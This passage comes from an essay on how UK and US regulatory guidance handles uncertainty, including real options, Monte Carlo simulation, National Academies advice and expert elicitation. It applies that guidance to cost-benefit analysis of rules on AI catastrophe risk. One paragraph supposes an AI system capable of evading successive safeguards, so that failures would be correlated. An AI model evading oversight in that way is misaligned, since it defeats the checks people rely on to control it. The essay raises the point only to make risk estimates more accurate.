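The 2026 edition keeps this method but adds that it usually needs probabilities, which can introduce "spurious accuracy". The flood wall example shows that this worry is reasonable, because the foundations are worth laying only if the chance of bad flooding is above 46 per cent. At 45 per cent, the expected net value is −1.5. The recommendation therefore depends on the chance being 50 per cent rather than 45, a distinction few people could defend.

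Circular A-4 uses real options to treat waiting for better information as an alternative to regulating now, whereas both editions of the Green Book use them mainly to design projects that can change later. In 2022 the Treasury added that flexibility "should not be used to justify delay". By this reasoning, a UK department might set light reporting duties for AI developers now, with powers to tighten them, while a US agency might be more inclined to consider postponing the rule.

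### Monte Carlo simulation

In 2022 HM Treasury described simulation as useful when several inputs were very uncertain, but set conditions for using it. Analysts needed mutually independent probability distributions that they knew or could reasonably estimate, a well-estimated model of the proposal's effects, and help from a specialist such as a statistician. The Treasury's example was flood prevention, where extreme rainfall has a statistical likelihood.

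A simulation of AI catastrophe would fail to meet at least two of these conditions. Nobody has a well-estimated model of how a rule would change the danger. The inputs are also unlikely to be independent, since a system that could evade one safeguard would probably be better than average at evading the next. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would underestimate the chance that both safeguards fail.

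HM Treasury's 2026 edition shortens all this to a few lines. Proposals with high costs and high risks "may require more advanced risk assessment techniques", such as Monte Carlo analysis. The section no longer includes the conditions, presumably because the Treasury wanted a shorter book, not because it had changed its mind. The conditions are still sound statistical advice, and a reviewer who knew the subject would raise them.

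### Transformational change

Most of these tools work best when a proposal changes a small part of an otherwise stable world. People consulted for HM Treasury's 2025 review said that the Green Book was useful for such marginal changes but less able to handle transformational ones. They were mainly concerned about investment in poorer regions, where a railway and new housing together might change a local economy in ways that neither would alone. The Treasury accepted the criticism and noted that transformational change is generally more uncertain.

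The new edition defines transformational change as "radical, permanent and qualitative". Such change typically involves tipping points, where a small change in one variable makes a whole system behave differently. A department that expects its proposal to be transformational must explain its assumptions and support them with evidence. *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (Government Actuary's Department, 2026) explains that caution is needed because such proposals are meant to change the conditions on which the forecasts rest.

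HM Treasury's 2022 guidance on transformation suits AI better than the 2026 version. It covered transformation that a policy aims at, transformation that a policy causes by accident, and transformation already under way around it. An AI safety rule would mostly respond to the third kind. The Treasury warned that simple extrapolation from the past would not predict how a transformed system behaves, and it called for research on wider effects before analysts compared options. The 2026 passage deals only with proposals that aim at transformation, so it gives little guidance to a department whose rule is meant to make someone else's transformation safer.

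### Reliance on the benefit-cost ratio

HM Treasury's 2025 review also found that officials still relied too heavily on the benefit-cost ratio. People complained that projects had to reach a threshold ratio, such as 1.0 or 2.0, to receive funding. Officials then spent too much effort finding benefits they could express in money, and projects whose benefits were hard to quantify lost out.

HM Treasury now tells analysts not to judge value for money by such thresholds. A proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has large benefits that analysts cannot express in money, although it should face rigorous scrutiny. Decision-makers should also consider their appetite for risk, since a high-risk, high-reward option may be poor value to someone particularly risk-averse.

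In HM Treasury's example of a summary table, a department compares ways to cut pollution by 95 per cent. New technology has the highest net value, £60 million, give or take £20 million, and a benefit-cost ratio of 3.0. Expanding the existing clean-up team has a net value of £55 million, give or take £5 million, and a ratio of 2.3. The department prefers the clean-up team because the technology is riskier. It also rejects regulation, which has the same net value as the clean-up team and a ratio of 2.9, because regulation may deter investment and people in low-income households would lose jobs. Regulation may cost £10 million more if businesses win a lawsuit, but the table doesn't include a probability for that.

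The Treasury therefore allows a department to be risk-averse and to report a risk without a probability, but it gives no formula for either. The 2023 Circular A-4 offered US agencies a method of accounting for risk aversion. In the UK example, the department uses its own judgment to decide that a lower but safer return is better, and another department could choose the technology based on the same figures.

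This freedom could help an AI safety rule. The Treasury considers effects on national security generally impossible to express in money. A department that put AI catastrophe in that category could describe the rule's main benefit in words and recommend the rule even with a benefit-cost ratio below one. A reviewer could object that analysts should use money values where possible, and that the government already has standard values for health. The department would also have to defend the rule's cost without any estimate of how far it lowered the danger, so a minister could not tell whether the rule was worth, for example, £50 million a year.

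## What the National Academies told agencies to report

The Green Book leaves departments to decide what a minister should see about uncertainty. US agencies have more detailed advice, much of it from expert committees of the National Academies, private institutions that advise the federal government. The committees' reports do not bind agencies, and most concern the EPA's work on chemicals and air pollution, but both OMB and the EPA have relied on them. A reviewer who doubted an agency's estimate of AI risk would find many of the relevant arguments in these reports.

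### Variability, uncertainty and defaults

Like Circular A-4, the Academies' committees distinguish variability from incomplete knowledge, which they call uncertainty. The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) uses body mass as an example. Body mass varies from person to person, and weighing more people describes that variation better without reducing it. More measurements do reduce a researcher's uncertainty about the population's average.

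Variability and uncertainty can give the same average but call for different decisions. Suppose 10,000 people drink from a reservoir that contains a new chemical. If the chemical poisons only the 1 per cent who carry a certain gene, 100 people will fall ill, and the agency could find and protect them. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that it poisons everyone, the expected number is also 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. Human extinction would be like the second case, because differences between people would hardly matter and the uncertainty would be about whether it happens at all.

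Analysts also must make assumptions they cannot test, such as how to convert a dose that harms rats into one that harms people. Since 1983, Academies committees have urged agencies to choose standard assumptions, or defaults, in advance so that staff cannot pick whichever assumption gives the answer they want. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, the Academies' 1994 report on the EPA, found that the agency had not fully explained its defaults and lacked clear principles for departing from them. The National Research Council noted in 2007 that the EPA had since departed from a default for chloroform, after new evidence about the cancer risk at low doses.

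An agency estimating AI risk would also need defaults, such as what counts as a catastrophe, how many years to cover, and how to treat experts who disagree. If it set these only after seeing the results, critics could fairly suspect it of choosing them to get the answer it wanted.

### Averaging models that disagree

The 1994 committee recommended reporting uncertainty separately for each competing model. It warned that merging different models could produce "misleading and perhaps meaningless hybrid risk estimates". Suppose one model predicts that a chemical leaking from a factory will reach the wells to the north, and another predicts that it will reach the wells to the south. Averaging the two locations would put the chemical at the factory, where nobody drinks the water, even though both models predict that it will reach wells.

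Averaging at the end largely reconciles Circular A-4's request for expected values with the committee's warning about averaging. The analyst first works out what filtering the northern wells, the southern wells or both would achieve under each model, then weights the results by the models' probabilities.

Disagreement remains about what the decision-maker should see. In a 2007 report on environmental models, another Academies committee objected to reducing a large study to one number "or even a single probability distribution", because it thought this gave analysts choices that belong to policy makers. Under Circular A-4, however, the main product of the most demanding level of analysis is a distribution of net benefits. Suppose half the experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other half at 1 in a million. The average is about 5 per cent, a figure that none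 of them believes. An agency head could use it to calculate an expected benefit, but she should also know that nearly all of that benefit depends on the first group being right.

### Bringing uncertainty into the main estimate

In 2000 the Senate told the EPA to ask the Academies how to estimate the health benefits of air pollution rules. The resulting National Research Council report, *Estimating the Public Health Benefits of Proposed Air Pollution Regulations* (2002), reviewed four EPA analyses from 1997 to 2000. The EPA gave probability distributions for its main estimates, but these included only random sampling error in the health studies, which arises because a different sample of people would have given a slightly different result. According to the National Research Council, the EPA dealt with many other uncertainties in side analyses, using several methods.

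The EPA had left out large uncertainties. It assumed, for example, that all types of particle were equally toxic, and said little about whether pollution caused the illnesses and deaths associated with it. The committee wanted the EPA to include these uncertainties in its main estimate, using expert judgement where data were missing. The EPA later asked experts for probabilities about deaths from fine particles.

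For example, a rule might prevent 1,000 deaths a year, give or take 200 for sampling error, if the pollutant causes those deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it does not, the expected number of deaths prevented falls only to 900, but the 5th percentile falls from about 800 to zero. An agency that reported only the sampling error would greatly understate the uncertainty in its estimate.

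The same applies to surveys about AI. An agency with answers from thousands of researchers could estimate the average probability they assign to catastrophe with a small margin of error. But that margin would not include the much larger uncertainty about whether the researchers as a group are badly wrong.

### The Risk Assessment Bulletin

OMB's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) would have turned advice of this kind into requirements for the whole government. It proposed seven standards for all risk assessments and nine more for "influential" ones, defined as those likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. Agencies that gave numerical estimates would have had to include a range of plausible values. Regulatory analyses would also have had to give a central or expected estimate whenever possible, and influential assessments would have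 had to give a distribution of the uncertainty where feasible.

According to *OMB and Risk Assessment*, a report for Congress (Copeland 2008), OMB released the bulletin on 9 January 2006 and invited public comments until 15 June. OMB, the EPA, NASA and five departments asked the Academies to review it. The review committee at first assumed that it would suggest amendments, but ended up agreeing unanimously that the bulletin was "fundamentally flawed" and that OMB should withdraw it.

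The National Research Council committee thought OMB was asking for more than the science could support. The bulletin also concentrated on human health and neglected the risks of engineered systems, such as power stations and air traffic control. The committee's sharpest criticism was that OMB, which enforces benefit-cost analysis, had not estimated the bulletin's own benefits and costs or shown which agencies were falling short. The committee recommended that OMB issue only goals and general principles, and leave agencies to write their own technical guidance and have it peer reviewed.

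OMB put the bulletin on hold in January 2007. In May, *Senate Watching Carefully as Risk Guidelines Reemerge* (Kim, 2007) reported that the White House might revive it and that two senators had urged OMB to abandon it. On 19 September, the head of OIRA and an official from the White House science office announced that OMB would not issue the bulletin. Their memorandum, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007), instead restated a set of principles from 1995.

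Insurance Journal (2007) quoted Dudley saying that OMB was following the Academies' recommendations. The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, described the administration as "at it again". Both views have some support. Dudley and Hays described the principles as goals and acknowledged that methods would vary between agencies. But they told agencies to give a range with any quantitative estimate, and promised to work with them on consistency.

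The memorandum also referred agencies to Circular A-4 for regulatory analysis, so an agency with a billion-dollar rule still had to attempt a formal uncertainty analysis. The Academies had just advised OMB against requiring methods that were not yet standard.

### Central estimates and plausible ranges

The committee agreed with OMB that a single estimate can mislead, but objected that OMB had not defined its terms. The bulletin allowed a central estimate to be a mean, a weighted figure based on different assumptions, or whatever estimate seemed most representative, and it used "central" and "expected" as synonyms. If nine of ten equally plausible models predict 1 death and the tenth predicts 991, the mean is 100 and the median is 1, and an agency could call either of them central. Estimates of AI catastrophe are likely to be skewed in the same way, because a probability near zero can rise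 much further than it can fall, so the choice of average could decide whether a rule passes.

The bulletin's use of "plausible" was no clearer. The National Research Council asked whether the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of people's exposure would make a plausible range, and found no answer in the bulletin. It also warned that a central estimate may fail to protect children, the sick and other vulnerable people. Circular A-4, by contrast, warns that cautious estimates overstate benefits. An agency can address both concerns by setting a limit that protects the most vulnerable and estimating the limit's benefits realistically.

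The committee also criticised the phrase "where feasible", asking whether agencies might hold studies with unwelcome results to a higher standard of feasibility. The same objection applies to "when feasible and appropriate" in the 2023 Circular A-4.

### Which methods were ready

The committee grouped methods by how widely scientists accepted them. Subjective probability and Monte Carlo simulation had nearly unanimous support. Expert elicitation and methods for dealing with competing models had passed peer review, but neither had a standard procedure. Methods for modelling how uncertain inputs depend on one another were still being researched. A reviewer therefore could not cite this committee to reject an AI catastrophe estimate simply for being subjective, but could question how the agency obtained and combined the experts' opinions.

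The committee's history of nuclear safety offers a partial precedent for AI. In 1957, a government study of reactor accidents concluded that nobody knew, or ever would know, the exact probability of a major release of radiation. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that probability by tracing the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. Four years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the study's overall figure reliable, but it still valued the method. Two influential inquiries into the accident at Three Mile Island then recommended using such analysis more, and by 1990 analysts were adding structured expert judgement to it.

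An unreliable first estimate can therefore lead to a useful method. But the commission credited the study with showing how to quantify sequences for which data existed. Reactor analysts had records of how often individual parts failed, while analysts of AI catastrophe have much less data.

NASA considered numerical safety goals in 1969 but did not adopt them, saying that managers would treat the numbers as absolute judgements. Another reason came to light after the Challenger accident in 1986. Early estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure had been so high that publishing them would have threatened the space programme. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry might have a similar motive to call a probability too uncertain to publish.

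### Fitting the analysis to the decision

The Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that agencies combine analysis with deliberation. People with a stake in the decision would help define the problem before the analysts began, and would discuss the findings as the work went on. In ordinary rulemaking, most members of the public comment only after the agency has drafted its proposal. For an AI rule, early discussion could settle whether the concern was extinction or a smaller disaster, so that analysts estimated the probability of the right event. The 1996 committee also warned that formal analysis may not help when the basic processes are too poorly understood.

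*Science and Decisions* (2009) set out three phases: formulating the problem, assessing the risks and managing them. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), which the EPA had requested, built on this framework. It advised agencies to plan their uncertainty analysis in the first phase and to do quantitative work only if it could affect the decision. One test is whether perfect information would change what the agency does.

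The made-up $60 million rule failed by $5 million because its annual benefits were equally likely to be $100 million or $10 million, which average $55 million. If the agency could learn which figure was right, it would adopt the rule only if benefits were $100 million, for a gain of $40 million. Perfect information is therefore worth ½ × $40 million = $20 million a year. If the rule cost only $5 million, the agency would adopt it in both cases, so the information would be worth nothing.

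Circular A-4 instead applies its strictest requirement to rules that reach a monetary threshold. An agency must attempt a formal analysis for a rule costing $1 billion even if the benefits are at least $5 billion on every plausible assumption. Under the committee's test, the agency could skip that analysis unless it might help the agency choose between versions of the rule. The Institute of Medicine noted that concerns about uncertainty had delayed some of the EPA's rules, including its work on dioxin. But a monetary threshold is easier to enforce, because an agency that wants to avoid an analysis can readily persuade itself that the result would not matter.

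The 2013 committee also wanted agencies to explain which uncertainties had affected a decision and which of those research could soon reduce. It wanted these explanations to be clear to both specialists and the public, because the EPA's accounts of uncertainty in its cost-benefit work were often obscure and hard to find.

### Deep uncertainty

The 2013 committee recommended different methods for three kinds of uncertainty.

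| Kind | What it covers | Can research reduce it? | Main methods for weighing costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability and heterogeneity | Natural differences between people, places and exposures | No, only describe it better | Statistics |
| Model and parameter uncertainty | Limited knowledge of causes and of the numbers in a model | Yes, in theory | Expert judgement |
| Deep uncertainty | Doubt about fundamental processes or assumptions | Probably not before the decision is due | Scenarios and robust decision-making |

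Deep uncertainty typically arises when scientists do not understand the underlying processes, disagree fundamentally about them, or have no method for describing them. The committee recommended looking for robust options, which give acceptable results across a range of scenarios, including pessimistic ones. The agency should then monitor the results and revisit its decision as it learns more. Circular A-4 is compatible with this approach because it allows agencies to use scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is very large.

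AI catastrophe seems to fit the definition well, because researchers disagree about how it might happen and a government may have to act before they agree. The Institute of Medicine thought expert elicitation was unlikely to be productive when the key parties to a decision disagreed about the model, the prior probabilities or the costs. An opponent of an AI rule could quote this against any probability an agency obtained from experts.

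Supporters could reply that deep uncertainty depends partly on the deadline, so a question too hard for a rule due next year may be manageable for one due in ten years. Elicitation could also show how far apart the experts are and why, even if they do not agree on a number.

Robust decision-making does not remove the need to judge probabilities either. A complete ban on advanced AI might prevent catastrophe in every scenario, but it would also always give up the technology's benefits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the worst scenarios are.

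## Monte Carlo simulation and EPA's rules for using it

The National Academies' 2007 committee found Monte Carlo simulation to be among the widely accepted methods. The EPA had set conditions for an acceptable simulation in 1997, and a worked example helps explain the reasons for them.

### A simulation step by step

Circular A-4's example of uncertain effects that feed into one another is an air pollution rule. The analyst first writes the chain as an equation:

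benefit = emissions cut × fall in pollution per ton cut × deaths prevented per unit of pollution × value per death prevented

She then gives each input a distribution. The figures here are made up.

| Input | Median | Range with about two-thirds of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut, tons a year | 100,000 | 82,000 to 122,000 |
| Fall in pollution per 100,000 tons, micrograms per cubic metre | 0.5 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
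| Deaths prevented per microgram | 400 | 240 to 660 |
| Value per death prevented | $10 million | $6.7 million to $14.9 million |

All four distributions are lognormal, which means the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is never negative and can rise much further above its median than it can fall below. The EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) suggests trying this shape for a quantity that is the product of many others. The "log standard deviation" measures the distribution's spread. The value per death prevented has a log standard deviation of 0.4, so about two-thirds of its values lie within a factor of 1.5 of the median.

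Next, a computer draws one value from each distribution. Suppose it draws 110,000 tons, 0.4 micrograms, 400 + 100 = 500 deaths and $8 million. Pollution falls by 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 micrograms, which prevents 220 deaths, a benefit of $1.76 billion. Another draw might be 90,000 tons, 0.7 micrograms, 450 deaths and $12 million, which gives a benefit of $3.4 billion. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results, and the 95th percentile is the value that only 500 of them exceed.

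With these inputs, the median benefit is $2.0 billion and the mean is about $2.7 billion, because a few very large results pull the average up. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about $0.55 billion and $7.2 billion. If the rule costs $2.3 billion, its expected benefit exceeds its cost by about $0.4 billion, but there is a 57 per cent chance that the actual benefit will be less than the cost.

The simulation also shows how misleading it is to combine several cautious assumptions. If the analyst sets each of the four inputs at its 95th percentile, she gets a benefit of about $24 billion. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws would produce a figure that high, because all four inputs are rarely so large together.

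She could have found the mean without a simulation, because when the inputs are independent and the model only multiplies them, the mean of the output is the product of the input means. The simulation gives her the rest of the distribution, and it still works when the model is too complicated for a formula. But each draw requires a full run of the model. EPA analysts have at times found their emissions and air quality models too complex to run thousands of times, and have simulated only the health effects and money values.

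### How many draws are enough

Two runs of the same simulation give slightly different answers because the draws are random. More draws reduce the difference, but extreme percentiles need more draws to stabilise than the median does. The EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), written for the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, gives an example in which 5,000 draws are enough to estimate the median to within 1 per cent, but not the 95th percentile. The EPA sets no minimum number, but analysts should run enough draws to stabilise whichever percentile matters for the decision.

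Rare disasters need many more draws. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance happens once in 10,000 draws on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it never happens in those draws, in which case an analyst could report an expected loss of zero. A million draws would include about 100 such events, give or take 10. It is easier to multiply the probability by the loss and simulate only the uncertainty about the probability.

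Latin hypercube sampling is a more efficient way to draw values. The computer divides each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, including those at the ends. The EPA generally recommends this method for complex models.

### Correlated inputs

The air pollution example treats its inputs as independent, meaning that a high value of one does not make a high value of another more likely. This assumption can greatly affect the result. Suppose a benefit is the product of two lognormal inputs, each with a log standard deviation of 0.8. If they are independent, the log standard deviation of the product is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the 95th percentile of the benefit is e^(1.645 × 1.13) = 6.4 times the median.

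If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.7, high values tend to occur together, and so do low values. The log standard deviation of the product rises to √(0.8² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.8²) = 1.475, and the 95th percentile rises to 11.3 times the median.

| Correlation | 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
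| 0 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.0 |

The median is the same in all three cases, but the mean is more than 50% higher when the correlation is 0.7 than when the inputs are independent. An analyst who overlooked the correlation could therefore reject a rule that would pass a test based on expected value.

OMB notes in Circular A-4 that ignoring correlation can make intervals too large. In this example, ignoring a positive correlation makes the interval much too small. OMB's remark holds if the correlation is negative, and often for net benefits, because the analyst subtracts costs from benefits. Suppose the standard deviation is $100 million for a rule's benefits and $60 million for its costs. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of net benefits is √(100² + 60²) = $117 million. But if the rule turns out to cover more firms than expected, benefits and costs will both rise. With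 a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of net benefits falls to $72 million. An agency that relied on OMB's remark to assume that ignoring correlations is always cautious could badly understate the chance of an extreme result.

Analysts often have no data from which to estimate a correlation. In that case, the EPA advises them to try a range of correlations and report how much the results change.

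### The 1997 policy

The EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), signed by its deputy administrator, Fred Hansen, declares simulation a viable method "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". EPA staff may not reject a risk assessment merely because it uses simulation. The policy sets eight conditions for the assessments that companies and others submit:

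1. State the purpose and scope, define the outcomes, and discuss any highly exposed or susceptible groups, such as children.
2. Document the data, models, software and important assumptions so fully that someone else could reproduce the results, and discuss how well the data represent the population.
3. Report sensitivity analyses, and use distributions for the inputs that matter most.
4. Discuss any moderate or strong correlations between inputs, and account for their effect on the result.
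5. Show every input and output distribution in tables and graphs, justify the choice of each, and separate variability from uncertainty where possible.
6. Discuss whether the middle and upper end of the result stay stable as the number of draws grows.
7. Report single-figure estimates as well, if possible, so that readers can compare the two.
8. Use exposure figures that match any fixed assumptions, such as body weight, behind the toxicity figures.

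Only the last condition is specific to chemicals. The others would suit a simulation of almost any risk, and they resemble what academic specialists were already asking for. *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (Burmaster and Anderson, 1994) proposed 14 principles, partly to make analysts distinguish their assumptions from their data.

In 2001 the EPA wrote that assessments should generally meet the eight conditions to ensure adequate data and credible assumptions. This seems optimistic, because the conditions mostly require disclosure, and an analyst can fully disclose a distribution supported by very little evidence. A reviewer could find that an AI risk estimate met nearly all the conditions and still think its data inadequate, and the policy gives no test for deciding whether the data are adequate.

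The policy also has a large exception for human health. It covers only exposure, meaning how much of a chemical people take in. The EPA excluded the dose-response relationship, meaning how much harm a given intake does, saying that the use of probabilities there needed further study. It made no such exception for risks to wildlife. The 2001 guidance kept the exception for human health and discouraged analysts from developing their own toxicity distributions for individual sites, because the EPA wanted a national consensus on each chemical first.

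An analyst following these documents would therefore simulate how much contaminated water people drink, which surveys can measure, but use a single figure for how dangerous the water is. Circular A-4 does not allow this for a billion-dollar rule, because the analyst has to include uncertainty about health effects in the distribution of benefits. An AI catastrophe estimate would depend mostly on how much harm a system of a given ability would do, which is the equivalent of dose-response.

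According to the EPA, a Monte Carlo simulation may be unnecessary if a deliberately pessimistic calculation already shows a risk well below the level of concern, or if the remedy is cheap. The EPA considers a simulation more useful when action is expensive and the case for it is marginal. The advice about cheap remedies makes sense for a contaminated site, which the agency can simply clean up, but Circular A-4 has no such exception for a cheap rule with benefits of $1 billion.

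### Superfund's three tiers

The 2001 guidance turns this advice into a three-tier procedure. The analyst first uses a single figure for each input and tests how sensitive the result is to each one. She stops there if the answer is clear. Otherwise, she can run a Monte Carlo simulation and then, if necessary, a more advanced one that treats variability and uncertainty separately. Before starting any simulation, she submits a plan to the EPA that covers the software, the model and the basis for each input distribution, which makes it harder to adjust the inputs after seeing the answer.

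The EPA's drinking water calculation shows how the second tier can change a decision. With the standard single figures, it assumes a 70 kg adult who drinks 2 litres of contaminated water a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. Suppose this gives a lifetime cancer risk of 1.2 in 10,000 at a hypothetical site. That is above Superfund's usual range of concern, 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, so the site appears to need cleaning up.

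But in an example distribution from the EPA, about half the population drinks more than 1 litre of tap water a day and only 10 per cent drinks more than 2. Suppose also that the median resident of this site stays 9 years, that only one in twenty stays more than 30, and that about two-thirds weigh between 56 and 87 kg. If these inputs are independent and lognormal, the simulation gives a median risk of about 2 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of about 8 in 100,000. The original 12 in 100,000 is roughly the 98th percentile.

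The EPA bases Superfund decisions on the highest exposure that is reasonably likely. It places this between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and recommends starting at the 95th. On that basis, the site's estimated risk falls within the range of concern instead of above it. The case for cleaning it up is weaker because the analyst now knows how cautious the first estimate was, not because the water is safer.

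A regulatory impact analysis depends mainly on the mean, so an agency that used the EPA's simulation methods for an AI rule should not also use the EPA's choice of percentile.

In the third tier, the analyst runs one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws values for quantities she is uncertain about, such as the true average intake of water. For each of these draws, the inner simulation generates thousands of simulated people with different weights and habits. With 1,000 outer draws and 5,000 inner draws for each, the computer calculates 5 million risks and produces 1,000 distributions. The differences between these distributions show how uncertain the analyst is.

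In the EPA's example of how to report the result, the analyst's best estimate is that 10 per cent of people face a cancer risk above 1 in a million, and she is 95 per cent sure that no more than 20 per cent do. If she had mixed variation between people with uncertainty about the risk in one simulation, a reader could not tell whether a few people were at high risk or whether everyone might be.

### The 2014 white paper and the position in 2026

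By 2014 the EPA had gone from permitting simulation to promoting it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) is a white paper by a panel of the EPA's Risk Assessment Forum, which had also organised the 1997 principles. The EPA said the paper's goal was to examine potential and actual uses of probabilistic methods and to encourage their use in the agency's decisions. The paper includes case studies of the kind the EPA had intended in 1997 to develop within a year for guidance and training. Another EPA web page, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment White Paper and Supporting Documents*, traces the growing role of these methods in the agency to the 1997 policy.

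These documents appear to be current. The EPA had the guiding principles on its website in October 2025, the white paper in March 2026, the 1997 policy in May 2026 and the Superfund guidance in June 2026. But staff do not necessarily follow every document listed there, and a new administration can neglect guidance without withdrawing it.

The EPA's 1997 policy and its Superfund guidance have never had much legal force. The policy creates no rights or obligations, and the EPA says that variations in how staff apply it are no reason to delay a decision. The EPA can change the Superfund guidance at any time. A reviewer in 2026 could cite both as published standards of good practice but could not block a rule for departing from them. Although the EPA no longer puts money values on avoided health effects, its analysts can still simulate the number of deaths prevented.

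### Where simulation breaks down

A simulation varies the inputs to the analyst's model but doesn't test the model itself. Suppose that, in the air pollution example, the pollutant is harmless below a certain concentration and the air is already below it. Reducing pollution further would have no benefit, yet all 10,000 draws would show one, because each multiplies the fall in pollution by a positive number of deaths avoided per unit. More draws would reduce the random variation in the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

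The EPA tells analysts to try other plausible models and see whether the results change. For example, an analyst estimating how much solvent will be in groundwater in ten years should compare several models of how it spreads before choosing a figure. The EPA accepts that nobody can describe every uncertainty in a model, but asks analysts to state which ones they have left out. This would be hard to do for AI, because the analyst would have to think of the routes to catastrophe herself, and running the simulation more times would not reveal any she had missed.

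The tails of the input distributions cause a different problem. Suppose an agency fits a lognormal curve to 100 observations of some loss, and the curve's 95th percentile is 3.7 times its median. A log-logistic curve, which has a heavier upper tail, can have the same median and 95th percentile. But at the 99.99th percentile, the loss is 20 times the median under the lognormal and 61 times under the log-logistic. A hundred observations are too few to show which figure is correct, because losses above that percentile occur only once in 10,000 cases.

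Statistical tests are little help here. The EPA warns that tests of how well a curve fits are better at ruling out bad fits than at finding good ones, and that one of the most common, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is less sensitive in the tails. The EPA also says it is statistically incorrect to run many curves through such tests and choose the one that scores best. If the tail of the result does not stabilize, the analyst should examine the quality of the information behind the tails of the inputs and describe it in words.

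When there are no observations, the analyst has to make up a distribution from a plausible range. Suppose she knows only that a disaster costing $1 trillion has an annual probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. She might treat every probability in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 1 in 200 and an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Or she might treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 920 and the expected loss $1.1 billion a year. Both are standard ways to represent ignorance, but the benefits of a rule that prevented the disaster for $2 billion a year would exceed its costs only under the first assumption.

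The EPA notes that such distributions are controversial without data, but allows them for preliminary work. Under the 2001 guidance, an analyst can put in a rough distribution and see whether the result depends on it. The roughness is harmless if the result does not. Otherwise, the analyst should collect better data or, where that is impossible, may have to stop. Decision-makers may then give more weight to the single-figure estimate. The EPA also lists a "false sense of accuracy when data are sparse" among the drawbacks of simulation.

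Analysts who want to avoid an arbitrary distribution usually ask specialists for one. The EPA permits this but warns that distributions based mainly on expert judgement "may be subject to considerable bias", and that readers may mistake them for measurements. After 10,000 draws, a curve based on judgement looks just like one built from data. So the EPA wants analysts to say clearly where they have used expert judgement, and to highlight it when it appreciably affects the result.

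## Probabilities obtained from experts

The 2003 Circular A-4 allows analysts to fill gaps in their data with probability distributions from experts, but OMB did not set out a procedure for obtaining them. It mentioned Delphi methods as one example and cited Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, which describes a quite different practice.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Early versions asked only for a best guess. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, object that a best guess doesn't show how unsure the expert is, although people usually consult experts because the answer is very uncertain. They leave such methods to "the realm of the quick and dirty". An agency assessing a billion-dollar rule could use Delphi, but it would have to ask for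 percentiles instead of a best guess.

Expert elicitation is the more careful procedure. EPA's *Expert Elicitation*, a web page about the agency's task force on the subject, defines it as a systematic process for expressing experts' judgements about uncertain quantities as probabilities.

### How an elicitation works

Cooke and Goossens wrote their guide for the European Commission, drawing on a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents. The guide has 15 steps, most of which come before the expert interviews.

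The analyst first defines the quantity to ask about, which should be something a person could observe, at least in principle. The model in the nuclear study used the rates at which radioactive material moves between layers of soil, which nobody can measure directly. The analysts therefore asked experts how long half of the material would take to pass a given depth, and calculated the rates from their answers.

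Specialists check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the whole future. If she would have to ask what the question meant, it is too vague. *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021), a white paper for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the example of whether tomorrow will be cloudy. The clairvoyant could not answer that, but she could say whether a named region will have complete cloud cover for more than half of the daylight hours. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050?" is also too vague until the agency specifies how many people must die, how quickly, and how directly AI must have caused the deaths.

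The analyst can ask experts to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate its parts. The parts are often easier to think about and show where experts disagree, but small differences in the estimates can produce a large difference in the result. If a disaster requires five steps and an expert gives each a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3 per cent. At 70 per cent for each step, it is about 17 per cent. Studies comparing the two approaches have had mixed results.

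Baxter and colleagues want experts who know the subject, can express their beliefs as probabilities, and have no financial or personal conflicts of interest. They also want the group to have a balanced range of opinions. Cooke and Goossens think that looking for impartial experts is futile because experts "have jobs, mortgages and professional reputations", and would disagree even if they had no interests at stake. They would rather have everyone with a stake in the decision agree beforehand on how to choose the experts and combine their answers. Anyone who later rejected the result would then have to explain why they had accepted the method. Their approach seems more practical for AI, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that a rule would cover.

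Experts also need training, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. One cause is anchoring, in which a person starts from a familiar number and adjusts it too little. In training, experts practise on questions whose answers the interviewer already knows.

In the interview, each expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An engineer who says 20, 30 and 60 days for a bridge repair thinks the repair has an even chance of taking more than 30 days and a 1 in 20 chance of taking more than 60. Interviewers ask for numbers because people mean very different things by words such as "likely". They also record each expert's reasons, so a reviewer can see whether two experts disagree about the evidence or have understood the question differently.

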